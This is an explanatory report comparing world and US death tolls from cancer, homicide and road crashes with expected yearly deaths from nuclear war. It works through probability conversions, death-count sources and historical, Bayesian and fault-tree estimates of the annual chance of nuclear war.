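# Comparing yearly deaths from cancer, homicide and road traffic with the expected deaths from nuclear war

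## What the comparison asks and how expected deaths are calculated

This report compares deaths from cancer, homicide and road crashes with the expected deaths from nuclear war to see which is the larger danger. Worldwide, cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, road crashes a little over one million and homicide somewhat under half a million, and next year's tolls will probably be close to this year's. Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But nine countries together hold thousands of warheads, and a war in which they used a large share of them could kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions.

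Past deaths are a good basis for estimating expected yearly deaths from cancer, homicide and road traffic, but a poor one for nuclear war. The world would have seen a count of zero if nuclear war could not happen, and could easily have seen the same count if it were possible but rare.

Risk analysts put steady tolls and rare catastrophes on one scale by comparing expected deaths: the probability of an event multiplied by the deaths it would cause. For nuclear war,

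expected deaths per year = p × N

The annual probability, p, is the chance that a nuclear war of a stated size begins in a given year, and the conditional death toll, N, is the number of people who would die if that war happened. For example, a 1% yearly chance of a war that kills 100 million people gives 0.01 × 100 million, or 1 million expected deaths a year, which is roughly the toll from road crashes.

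"Expected deaths" here means the statistical average over a very long run of years. In this calculation, nuclear war kills no one in 99 years out of 100 and 100 million people in the remaining year, which averages to a million deaths a year. For cancer, the average is nearly the same as the forecast for any given year, because the toll adds up millions of separate illnesses and chance evens out. The average for nuclear war is not a forecast for next year, since no single year in the calculation has a million deaths.

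Nuclear wars could differ in size, so the calculation multiplies the yearly probability of each size of war by the deaths it would cause, then adds the results. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 0.5% chance of a regional war that kills 20 million people and a 0.2% chance of a global war that kills a billion. The regional war contributes 100,000 expected deaths a year and the global war 2 million. The global war accounts for about 95% of the total despite being less likely. Leaving out the worst case therefore usually omits most of the expected deaths.

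### Yearly chances, chances over a century, and "once in a century"

A probability of nuclear war means little without a time period. Martin Hellman, the Stanford engineer who co-invented public-key cryptography and later turned to nuclear risk, makes this point in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a 2012 Stanford course handout. When people ask him for the probability of nuclear war, he replies that they should ask for the probability per year.

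Getting from a yearly chance to a chance over many years takes one step of reasoning. Assume that the annual probability p stays the same and that a quiet year makes the next one neither safer nor more dangerous. The chance of getting through one year without war is then 1 − p. Getting through T years means getting through every one of them, which has a chance of (1 − p)^T. What remains is the cumulative probability P, the chance of at least one war in T years:

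P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

Engineers use the same formula for storms. In the US Defense Department design manual *UFC 4-159-03* (2005), the worked example is a ship that stays at one site for 20 years. An event with a 1% chance each year has an 18.2% chance of striking the ship at least once in that time.

When p × T is small, multiplication is accurate enough. A 0.1% yearly chance comes to about 1% over ten years and a little under 10% over a hundred. When the product is large, multiplication gives much too high a figure. For a 1% yearly chance over 100 years, it gives 100%, while the formula gives 63%.

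Small differences in p also lead to larger differences in cumulative risk over time. Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, borrows an illustration from the investor Warren Buffett. If terrorists have a 10% chance of setting off a nuclear bomb each year, the chance of at least one attack in 50 years is 99.5%. If the yearly chance is 1%, the 50-year chance falls to 39.5%.

Forecasters often quote a chance over a decade or a century, so the calculation needs the reverse formula too:

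p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, judged in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years was more likely than not. He bet $51 against colleagues' $49 that one would happen, and lost. A 51% chance over ten years is equivalent to a constant yearly chance of 1 − 0.49^(1/10), or about 6.9%. Dividing 51% by ten gives 5.1%, which is too low.

The third way to express the same number is the return period, which is one divided by the annual probability. An event with a 1% annual probability has a return period of 100 years and is often called a "once-in-a-century" event. The US Geological Survey's *Floods* explains that a "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and that a flood last year does not lower the chance of another this year. Houston had 500-year floods three years in a row, according to GFDRR, a disaster-risk facility hosted by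 the World Bank.

A once-in-a-century event happens once per century on average, but not once in every century. The table in *Probability of Natural Hazard Event Occurrence for Various Periods of Time*, from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), gives the chance of at least one 100-year event as 10% over 10 years, 26% over 30 years, 39% over 50 years and 63% over 100 years. The event therefore doesn't happen at all in 37% of centuries. It happens exactly once in another 37% and two or more times in the remaining 26%.

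The most damaging confusion is between two phrases that sound alike. "A once-in-a-century nuclear war" means an annual probability of 1%, while "a 1% chance of nuclear war this century" means an annual probability of about 0.01%, or about one war every 10,000 years on average. For the same death toll, expected yearly deaths therefore differ a hundredfold. The rows below assume that a war would kill 100 million people and change only the annual probability.

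| Annual probability | Return period | Chance over 10 years | Chance over 100 years | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 65% | 99.997% | 10 million |
| 1% | 100 years | 9.6% | 63% | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 1.0% | 9.5% | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10,000 |

In the second row, expected deaths from nuclear war are similar to deaths from road crashes. In the last row, they are far below deaths from homicide. A reader who mistakes one phrase for the other would switch conclusions without noticing.

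The language of flood risk applies only partly to nuclear war. Hydrologists want at least ten years of measurements before they calculate a river's return period, and they revise it when someone builds a dam. No such measurements exist for nuclear war, and its yearly chance varies a lot. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, accepts that the chance peaked during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and rose again during the wars in Georgia and Ukraine. He still thinks a constant rate is reasonable for looking ahead, since nobody can tell when the next crisis will come. That seems right for a long-run average, but the average is a poor guide to any particular year, and a 1,000-year return period does not guarantee 1,000 years without a nuclear war.

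### Where the comparison comes from

Writers on weapons policy have long compared deaths from common causes with deaths from weapons, usually to argue that governments worry about the wrong things. Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, gave a list that others then repeated. Cancer killed about 565,000 Americans a year, tobacco 440,000, obesity perhaps 400,000 and infections caught in hospital 99,000, roughly 1.5 million in all. Bioterrorism had killed no US citizens in the twentieth century and five in the twenty-first, all in the anthrax letter attacks of 2001. The total is too high because it includes many tobacco deaths twice, once as cancer deaths, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. Leitenberg's argument was about spending, as Congress had authorised $57 billion for biological defence since those attacks.

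Slides from CISSM (2019), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, give a worldwide version of the list. It includes poverty at 7.3 million deaths a year, smoking at 5 million, warfare at 1 million or more and bioterrorism at 0. The slides give a total of 22.6 million a year, or 452 million when projected ten years back and ten years forward.

Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank in Washington, added nuclear weapons to the list in *Death by Number* (Krepon 2010), a short post on the blog Arms Control Wonk. He copied Leitenberg's American figures and added an entry of 0 for deaths from battlefield use of nuclear weapons, excluding Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He wrote that the last two numbers "could increase radically at any time".

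That caveat is the weak point of every such list. Projecting 22.6 million deaths a year forward is sensible for smoking and malaria, but projecting zero deaths from nuclear war assumes that its probability is zero, which the record can't establish. If the annual probability of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been about 44%. The lists also omit homicide and road deaths.

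Astronomers faced the same difficulty with asteroids, which have killed no large number of people in recorded history. They multiplied the number of people an impact would kill by its probability per year. In *The Impact Hazard*, Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993) estimated that an impact big enough to ruin harvests worldwide would kill about 1.5 billion people and happens roughly twice in a million years, which averages 3,000 deaths a year. For an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, they estimated 5 billion deaths every 100 million years, or only 50 a year. A deadlier event can therefore have fewer expected deaths per year if it is much rarer.

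Two of the three then added the result to a list of ordinary dangers, which The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* reprints. An American's chance of dying in a motor vehicle accident was 1 in 100, by murder 1 in 300 and from an asteroid or comet 1 in 40,000. The list thus compares road deaths and homicide with a catastrophe that does not appear in death statistics. The physicist Max Tegmark has since applied the same kind of multiplication to nuclear war.

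Hellman used expected deaths to compare nuclear terrorism with nuclear war. After the Cold War, many American leaders considered nuclear terrorism a greater threat than war between states. Barack Obama said in 2014 that a nuclear weapon going off in Manhattan worried him more than Russia did. In his 2020 comments, Hellman replied that a terrorist bomb would probably kill fewer than 100,000 people, whereas an all-out nuclear war could be expected to kill more than a billion. Terrorism would therefore be the greater risk only if it were more than 10,000 times as likely as war. Using more cautious figures of 1 million deaths from terrorism and 100 million from war, he still held that war was the greater risk. He proposed an annual probability of about 1% for full-scale war, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%.

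The first version of the argument is very strong, since no serious estimate makes nuclear terrorism 10,000 times as likely as nuclear war. The cautious version can fail, because it needs war to be at least one hundredth as likely as terrorism. The physicist Richard Garwin once told Congress that the chance of nuclear terrorism was 10% to 20% a year. If the yearly chance is 20% for terrorism and 0.1% for war, the cautious tolls give 200,000 expected deaths a year from terrorism and 100,000 from war. If the chance of war is instead 1%, Hellman's own figure, war causes five times as many expected deaths as terrorism. Hellman chose round numbers for both tolls to show the size of the gap, and did not model either one.

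The same calculation can start with a tolerable number of deaths and work out a tolerable probability, as the American military tried to do in the 1950s. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) drew on an Army study that compared earthquakes, floods and other American disasters of the previous fifty years with bombs that would do equal damage. The Army's analysts reasoned that the country had survived those disasters and so could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate. They allowed a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an accident with the largest hydrogen bombs, and 1 in 125 for small atomic bombs.

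In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman inferred that these numbers came from a rule allowing about 500 expected deaths a year, the usual American toll from natural disasters. Dividing 500 by the number of deaths in a catastrophe gives the highest yearly probability the rule allows. The limit is 1 in 200 a year for a terrorist bomb that kills 100,000 Americans and 1 in 200,000 for a war that kills 100 million. In a summary for the Federation of American Scientists, he wrote that most people he asks guess that deterrence will last on the order of 100 years, which would make war 2,000 times as likely as the rule allows. Hellman does not endorse the rule, and he found the original work sloppy because its limit for the largest bombs would imply 50 million American deaths from a single accident.

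The officers who wrote the 1957 report doubted that the public would treat the two kinds of death alike. They thought people would accept an earthquake as tragic and unavoidable but blame the military for a nuclear accident. Research on risk perception, summarised by Morrison and colleagues, supports this view. Experts' judgements of risk follow expected yearly deaths quite closely, while other people also consider dread, whether anyone can control the danger, and the threat to future generations. Expected deaths leave out these factors, and whether they should count is a question of values.

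### The steps in order

The full comparison runs through seven steps.

1. Count the yearly deaths from cancer, homicide and road crashes, either for the whole world or for one country, and keep to the same population from then on.
2. State which nuclear war is in question and estimate its annual probability, from the historical record, from past crises or from expert forecasts. Convert any figure that covers a decade or a century.
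3. Estimate the conditional death toll of that same war. Mismatches creep in here. A survey that Senator Richard Lugar's office published in 2005, which Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, examines, asked experts about a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world within ten years. Multiplying their answers by the toll of a full-scale war would inflate the result enormously.
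4. Multiply, and set the product beside the common causes. It often helps to work out the break-even death toll as well, which is the yearly toll of the common cause divided by p. At a 1% annual probability, nuclear war equals a cause that kills 1 million people a year if it would kill 100 million, and it equals cancer only if it would kill about a billion. The two factors may also be linked: Scouras warns that smaller arsenals could lower the toll of a war and at the same time make war more likely.
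5. Choose the time horizon, since a yearly average and the chance of a catastrophe within one lifetime can leave very different impressions.
6. Choose what to count: deaths, years of life lost, or also the people who would never be born.
7. Decide what the answer is for. A ranking of dangers by size does not yet tell anyone where the next dollar or the next year of work would save the most lives.

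## Counting deaths from cancer, homicide and road traffic

The yearly death tolls from cancer, homicide and road traffic are all estimates. In rich countries a doctor or coroner certifies the cause of almost every death, so statisticians can add up the certificates. Many poorer countries register only some of their deaths, so researchers there rely on surveys, police records and models. Deaths from road crashes and homicide are harder to count than cancer deaths because many of the victims live in countries with weak records.

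World figures for each cause mostly come from the UN agency responsible for it or from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), a project led from the University of Washington that estimates deaths from every cause. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) describes how the study turns records into estimates. The researchers collected 55,761 data sources, including "verbal autopsies", in which an interviewer asks relatives about the dead person's symptoms and infers the cause. They discarded any source that captured less than half of the deaths in its place and year, and scaled the others up to full coverage. They also reassigned deaths with "garbage codes", which are entries such as heart failure that do not identify the underlying cause. For places with few or no records, they used statistical models to estimate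 deaths. They calculated each figure 250 times with varying inputs and took the middle 95% of the results as the uncertainty range.

### Cancer

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), publishes its own estimates under the name GLOBOCAN. *Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung, Filho and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate, 9,762,507 deaths in 2024. The data support about two significant figures, so 9.8 million is a fair summary. Cancer causes roughly one in six deaths worldwide. Lung cancer alone killed about 1.9 million people, more than road crashes and homicide combined.

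For countries with good death records, IARC projects the recorded deaths forward a few years to 2024. Where a country records cancer cases better than cancer deaths, the agency multiplies the number of new cases by a modelled ratio of deaths to cases. That method depends on good case records, and only one country in three reports high-quality ones, according to UICC, an international federation of cancer organisations.

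GBD's estimate for 2023 is higher, at about 10.4 million deaths, with a range of roughly 9.7 to 10.9 million. It leaves out non-melanoma skin cancer, which is common but rarely fatal. GLOBOCAN's total without that cancer is 9.7 million, so the two sources differ by about 7%. Some of the gap probably comes from the garbage codes, because reassigning vague entries adds cancer deaths that the certificates did not attribute to cancer. The two teams also use different models for countries without usable records.

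### Road crashes

WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts road deaths at 1.16 million in 2025. *Global, regional, and national burden of road injuries 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Road Injuries Collaborators, 2026) estimates 1.34 million in 2023, with a range of 1.04 to 1.58 million.

The two-year difference in date explains only perhaps 15,000 of this gap of 180,000 deaths, because WHO's own count has been falling by less than 1% a year. Most of the rest must come from differences in method. Police reports often miss people who die in hospital days after a crash, and death certificates sometimes record an injury without mentioning a vehicle. Both organisations correct for these omissions, but with different models. The corrections matter most in low-income countries, where the GBD team puts the death rate at 43.8 per 100,000 people, about six times the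 rate in high-income countries.

WHO's figure is well within GBD's range, so the two are broadly consistent. Using the GBD figure instead would raise the number of road deaths by about 16%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about nuclear war.

### Homicide, and where war deaths go

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) collects homicide figures from governments every year. UNODC's *Intentional Homicide* (2026), a guide to the data, defines the crime as an unlawful killing by someone who meant to cause death or serious injury. Some governments send police figures and others send figures from death certificates.

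Many countries report no homicide figures in a given year, so UNODC estimates them. If a country has reported only once since 2000, UNODC applies that year's rate to every other year. With two to eight reports, it interpolates linearly between them and uses the first and last values for earlier and later years. With more than eight, it projects the ends of the series with a smoothing formula that follows the recent trend. A country that has never reported gets its region's average rate, except in Africa, where UNODC first sorts countries into three groups by how insecure they are. National laws also classify killings differently. UNODC's total for India, for example, includes dowry deaths and some killings that Indian law does not class as murder.

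The most recent worldwide total in UNODC's *Global Study on Homicide* is 458,000 victims in 2021, a high year compared with the usual 400,000 to 450,000. Two calculations give a figure for 2024:

- The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 5.1 victims per 100,000 people. Multiplied by a world population of about 8.16 billion, that comes to 416,000.
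- UNODC and UN Women's *Femicides in 2024* (2025) estimates that killers murdered about 83,000 women and girls. The Statistics Division puts the female share of victims at 20%, which implies 415,000 victims in all.

Both calculations start from UNODC's records, so their agreement suggests that the arithmetic is right but not that the data are accurate. The female share is also rounded. A share of 19.5% would make the second total 426,000, and a share of 20.5% would make it 405,000.

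UNODC publishes no range for the 2024 homicide total, but it does for killings of women by partners and relatives, which it estimates at 50,000, give or take about 11%. The agency warns that this range covers only errors from filling in data for missing countries and is not a true confidence interval. The range is about 1% either way for the Americas and about 14% for Africa. If the whole homicide count had the same 11% uncertainty, its plausible range would be about 370,000 to 460,000.

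These totals exclude war deaths. The Sustainable Development Report (2026), a yearly scorecard of countries, notes that intentional homicide excludes killing in armed conflict. The UN tracks those deaths under a separate indicator, which recorded at least 48,011 civilian deaths in 2024 and 37,163 in 2025. The boundary is sometimes unclear, because killings in a riot count as homicide but killings in a civil war do not, and officials have to decide when unrest has become a war.

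UNODC's definition of homicide includes killings by terrorists, so a terrorist nuclear bomb that killed 100,000 people would raise the world's homicide count for that year by about a quarter. Deaths in a nuclear war between states would not count as homicides, so the homicide count does not overlap with the expected deaths from nuclear war.

### The United States

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used death certificates to count about 613,000 cancer deaths and 23,000 homicides in the United States in 2023. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted about 41,000 road deaths that year. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population but account for about 6% of its cancer deaths, partly because they are older than the world average.

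Homicide totals depend on the type of record used, even in a rich country like the United States. The FBI works from police reports, and its estimate for 2023 was about 20,000 murders, some 3,000 fewer than the CDC's count of homicides. A medical examiner records a homicide whenever one person deliberately injures and kills another, but the FBI leaves out killings that police judge to be justified, such as self-defence, and has to estimate figures for police departments that do not report. The CDC's total for road deaths is also a few thousand higher than NHTSA's, which includes only people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road.

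### How many of these deaths are premature

Researchers define premature death in two ways. GBD researchers count a death as premature if it comes before the standard life expectancy, which they calculate from the lowest death rate in any country at each age. By that definition, a cancer death at 80 is premature. Much of public health instead uses a fixed cut-off of 70, and GBD researchers also calculate the chance of dying before that age. Sung and colleagues use a cut-off of 75.

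The fixed cut-offs reduce the cancer count, since only a little over half of the world's cancer deaths occur before age 70 and about two thirds before 75. Applying those shares to GLOBOCAN's 9.8 million deaths gives a little over 5 million before 70 and about 6.5 million before 75.

The counts for road deaths and homicides fall much less. Roughly 85% of road deaths and 95% of homicides occur before age 70, which leaves about 1 million road deaths and 390,000 homicides. The shares for all three causes are approximate and could be off by several percentage points, but cancer's lead clearly narrows. Cancer kills more than eight times as many people as road crashes at all ages, but only about five times as many before 70. The ratio of cancer deaths to homicides falls from about 24 to about 13.

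Sung and colleagues also report that 11.0% of men and 7.6% of women would die of cancer before 75 if nothing else killed them first. These are percentages of all men and women, so they do not show what share of cancer deaths are premature.

People killed by homicide or road traffic tend to die younger than people who die of cancer. The GBD team puts the average age at death from all causes at 63.4 in 2023, treating each person as having died at the midpoint of their age group (17.5 for someone aged 15 to 19). The median age at death from cancer is a little under 70 worldwide, since slightly more than half of cancer deaths come before that age. In the United States it is about 75. The average road victim is probably in their early forties and the average homicide victim in their thirties.

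The published age patterns fit those rough averages. Road injuries are the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29, according to WHO. Global Issues' *Homicide a bigger killer than armed conflict and terrorism combined* (2023) reports, from UNODC's study, that 15% of the people murdered in 2021 were children. Average age at death also depends on the population. For men, it is 74.8 in the high-income countries and 35.6 in sub-Saharan Africa, where populations are young and many children die. The differences in age will matter more when counting years of life lost, because a homicide typically takes away more years than a cancer death.

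### Recent trends

Cancer deaths are rising mainly because the world's population is growing and ageing. The same is true of non-communicable diseases as a whole, the group that includes cancer, heart disease and diabetes. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) found that these diseases caused the loss of 1.45 billion years of healthy life in 2010 and 1.80 billion in 2023, a rise of about 24%. Adjusted for population growth and ageing, the rate fell by 4.1%, so a person of a given age was somewhat better off in 2023 than in 2010.

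Freddie Bray, who heads IARC's cancer surveillance branch, calculates that cancer rates would have to fall by 2% every year to keep the number of deaths from rising. If rates stay constant, IARC projects 17.5 million cancer deaths in 2050. The figure of 9.8 million deaths a year is only slightly too low for a calculation about the next year or two.

Road deaths are falling slowly. iRAP, a charity that rates the safety of roads, reports in *WHO new data* that they fell by 9% between 2011 and 2025, based on WHO's figures. Deaths fell by 36% in WHO's European region but rose by 17% in its African region. The United States was among the few countries that got clearly worse, with its road death rate rising by 13.2% between 2010 and 2023, according to Health Policy Watch. American road deaths then fell in both 2024 and 2025, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

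The world's homicide rate fell from 5.9 victims per 100,000 people in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024, a drop of 14%. Because the population grew, the number of victims fell by only about 5%, from roughly 440,000 to 415,000. The fall was not steady, with a peak in 2021. The FBI estimates that murders in the United States fell by about 15% in 2024, to roughly 17,000.

*Five women killed every hour by partners or family members* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that UNODC and UN Women have since estimated that 78,000 women and girls were killed in 2025. If they were still a fifth of homicide victims, the total would be about 390,000. It is too early to treat this lower total as a real decline. When the agencies' estimate of killings by partners and relatives fell from 51,100 in 2023 to about 50,000 in 2024, they attributed most of the change to differences in which countries had sent data.

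### Common mistakes and the counts to use

The most damaging mistake with these counts is to mix American and world figures. Comparing the 613,000 American cancer deaths with the expected worldwide deaths from nuclear war understates cancer deaths by a factor of 16. American cancer deaths should be compared with expected American deaths from nuclear war.

People also confuse rates with counts. The title of WHO's announcement refers to a 21% fall in road deaths, but that is the fall in deaths per person, and the number of deaths fell by only 9%. Health Policy Watch repeated the error. Someone who worked backwards from the 21% would conclude that 1.47 million people died on the roads in 2011, when WHO's figures imply about 1.27 million. The product p × N is a number of deaths, so it has to be compared with a count.

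Outdated figures cause smaller errors here. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), a fact sheet dated 1 May, still gives 1.19 million road deaths a year, 3% above the figure WHO published that July. Using the homicide total for 2021 instead of the estimate for 2024 adds about 10%. Mistaking new cancer cases for cancer deaths is a more serious error, because the 20.6 million new cases in 2024 are more than twice the number of deaths.

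The later calculations use the counts in the table. The world figures for cancer and homicide are for 2024, the world figure for road crashes is for 2025, and the American figures are for 2023. The ranges for cancer and road crashes are GBD's for 2023, and the range for homicide is the rough one worked out above.

| Cause | World deaths per year | Plausible range | World deaths before 70 (approximate) | US deaths per year |
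|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 9.8 million | 9.7–10.9 million | 5 million | 613,000 |
| Road crashes | 1.16 million | 1.04–1.58 million | 1 million | 41,000 |
| Homicide | 415,000 | 370,000–460,000 | 390,000 | 23,000 |

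## Estimating the yearly probability of nuclear war from history and crises

Estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war differ by a factor of ten or more because there have been no nuclear wars since 1945 from which to calculate a rate. Analysts instead use the 81 years without nuclear war and the occasions in those years when one might have started.

### What 81 quiet years can support

If the probability of nuclear war had been p in every year since 1945, the chance of getting through all 81 years without one would be (1 − p)^81.

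| Annual probability | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

A 10% yearly chance of nuclear war is almost impossible to reconcile with the record, but low values are much harder to tell apart. The current run of years without nuclear war is only about 2.2 times as likely at a yearly chance of 0.01% as at 1%. Someone who initially found those two values equally plausible should therefore favour the lower one by only roughly two to one, even though they differ a hundredfold. Steward likewise concludes in *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence*, a paper from a US Air Force research centre, that the data cannot distinguish a war that comes once in 100 years from one that comes once in 10,000.

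The record of 81 years without nuclear war puts an upper bound on the yearly probability p. Statisticians usually set this bound at the value of p that would give such a record a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^81 = 0.05 gives 3.6%. The "rule of three" divides 3 by the number of years without nuclear war and gives nearly the same answer, 3/81 or about 3.7%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The true value could be anywhere below the bound. The bound also falls slowly, and lowering it to 0.1% a year would take 3,000 years without nuclear war.

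A best guess for p, unlike an upper limit, requires a prior, which is a spread of belief over the possible values of p before looking at the evidence. Bayes' theorem then reweights each value by how probable it makes the observed history. Laplace's rule starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After n years without a nuclear war, the density of belief at each value is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The average of that distribution is 1/(n + 2), which for 81 years is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

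As Lundgren (2013) explains in *What Are the Odds*, many Bayesian statisticians prefer a different starting point, the Jeffreys prior, when they know nothing about a probability. It puts more weight on values near 0% and 100% than on values in the middle. After n years without nuclear war, the average estimate is 0.5/(n + 1). For 81 years, that is 0.5/82, or about 0.6% per year.

The twofold gap comes entirely from the priors. Laplace's rule adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a nuclear war and one without, and the Jeffreys version adds half of each. Since the real record contains no nuclear wars, the numerator of each estimate comes only from the imaginary years. Using Laplace's rule instead of the Jeffreys version therefore doubles the expected deaths from nuclear war, whatever the assumed death toll. Someone who started with a tenth of an imaginary war would get about 0.12%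 a year from the same 81 years. Both standard priors imply a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year, so a sceptic could reasonably start lower.

Analysts also disagree about which years to count. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* (2019) divides the one war in which a country used nuclear weapons by the 74 years up to 2019, which gives 1.4% a year. It then gives reasons to distrust that figure, chiefly that the United States faced no threat of nuclear retaliation in 1945. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* counts from 1955, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads. The 71 years since then without nuclear war give a Laplace estimate of 1.4%, so the starting date makes little difference to the result.

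The size of the war matters much more. Since 1945 nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war or fought an all-out nuclear war, so Laplace's rule gives a yearly probability of 1.2% for both. Both figures could be right only if every use of a nuclear weapon led to all-out war. The years without nuclear use are most useful for estimating the chance of any wartime use. An estimate for full-scale war must multiply that chance by the probability of escalation.

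These formulas also all treat every year as alike. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis, about 0.13% of the time, probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk since 1955. If risk is that concentrated, it makes sense to study the crises themselves.

### Multiplying a chain of events

Crises between nuclear powers have happened often enough to count. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a set of slides by the Harvard nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn, draws the path to nuclear war as peace, crisis, conflict and nuclear use. Putting a number on each step gives

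p = crises per year × chance that a crisis turns violent × chance that violence turns nuclear

Each chance assumes that the step before it has already happened, which is why multiplying them is legitimate.

A rough estimate multiplies the yearly rate of crises, the share that lead to direct fighting between nuclear-armed states, and the chance that such fighting goes nuclear. All three are uncertain because they rest on few cases. Steward names three crises in which nuclear war seemed a real possibility: Cuba in 1962, the Middle East war of 1973, and the Kargil war between India and Pakistan in 1999. Adding Ukraine in 2022 and the India–Pakistan clash of 2025 makes five in 81 years, or 6.2% a year. Nuclear-armed states fought each other directly in two of the five, Kargil and 2025, so the share is 40%. Neither fight went nuclear, and Laplace's rule for zero cases out of two gives a chance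 of 1 in 4. Multiplying the three gives about 0.6% a year.

The number of crises cancels out of this calculation, because a longer list would raise the first factor and lower the second by the same proportion. This leaves the rate of fights, two in 81 years, multiplied by a chance of nuclear use that is almost entirely assumed. Using the Jeffreys version for the last step lowers the answer to 0.4%.

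Hellman's 2008 analysis has the same structure with different steps. He considered only crises over Cuba and full-scale war between the United States and Russia. His Stanford University handout explains the analysis without the heavier mathematics.

| Step | Hellman's input | Running result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could set off a crisis over Cuba | 3 times in 50 years | 6% |
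| It leads to a major crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| The crisis leads to use of a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% |
| That use leads to full-scale war | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

The three possible triggers were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a full crisis. As in the rough example, the number of triggers cancels, so the first two rows reduce to one crisis in 50 years. Hellman has since merged the two rows into a single rate, arguing that fewer inputs leave less room for unconscious bias.

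A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. One crisis in the 66 years since 1960 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 12 years to one every 2,600. The third row depends on what people in the White House thought in 1962. Their estimates ran from 1% to 50%, and Hellman dropped the low end because the Americans had not known about some of the Soviet nuclear weapons in and around Cuba. Keeping the 1% would lower the bottom of the range for full-scale war from 0.02% to 0.002%. He also left out every crisis that did not involve Cuba, which lowers the estimate, so he calls his result a lower bound.

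Hellman now prefers 1% a year for full-scale nuclear war, to the nearest power of ten. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) reaches this figure by ruling out 10% and 0.1%. At 10% a year, we would expect about six such wars in sixty years, and the chance of seeing none would be 1 in 400. At 0.1% a year, the world would last about 1,000 years on average before such a war, and with a crisis like Cuba every sixty years or so, it would go through ten to twenty of them. Hellman thinks it imprudent to expect to survive so many, since he puts the chance of full-scale war in each at more than 10%.

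He argues convincingly against a yearly probability of 10%, but less so against 0.1%. If each crisis had a 10% chance of leading to war, one crisis every sixty years would contribute only 0.17% a year, which is much closer to the 0.1% he rejects than to 1%. Reaching 1% would take a 60% chance of full-scale war in each crisis, or a large contribution from smaller crises and false alarms.

### A model of war by mistake

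*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the chance of one kind of nuclear war, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. The estimate comes from a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use to show which combinations of failures would cause an accident. In this fault tree, war requires a false alarm, a decision by the warning staff to report it to the country's leaders, and a decision by a leader to launch.

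In the American system, a signal from one type of sensor sets off a low-level conference. If a different type of sensor confirms it, for example radar after a satellite, the staff hold a threat assessment conference. Only if they are highly confident that an attack is under way do they call a missile attack conference, which brings in the president. Between 1977 and 1983 there were 43 to 255 low-level conferences a year. There were two threat assessment conferences in some years and none in others, and there is no public record of a missile attack conference. Barrett and colleagues assumed that in a crisis, a single alarm that the staff could not explain in time might also reach the president. They put the yearly chance of such a crisis at 0% to 6%, most likely 2%, and its length at 13 to 30 days.

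The evidence is thinnest for the leader's decision whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one warning that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, in 1995, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket. President Boris Yeltsin did not launch. For steps that had never failed, they assumed a uniform prior, as Laplace's rule does. With one case and no launch, this gives an average launch probability of 1 in 3.

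They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from its range. The median result was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. Some very high results pull the mean above the median. The mean is better for calculating expected deaths because it averages over the uncertainty in p. If leaders would believe a warning only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to 1%.

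Several inputs could be badly off:

- The alarm counts are over forty years old, and the United States stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s.
- The model gives Russia the same procedures and alarm rates as the United States.
- Barrett and colleagues themselves think that their figures for crises and for nuclear terrorism, which can also set off a false alarm in the model, are probably too high.
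- They left out other ways for a mistaken war to start, which would push the true risk up.

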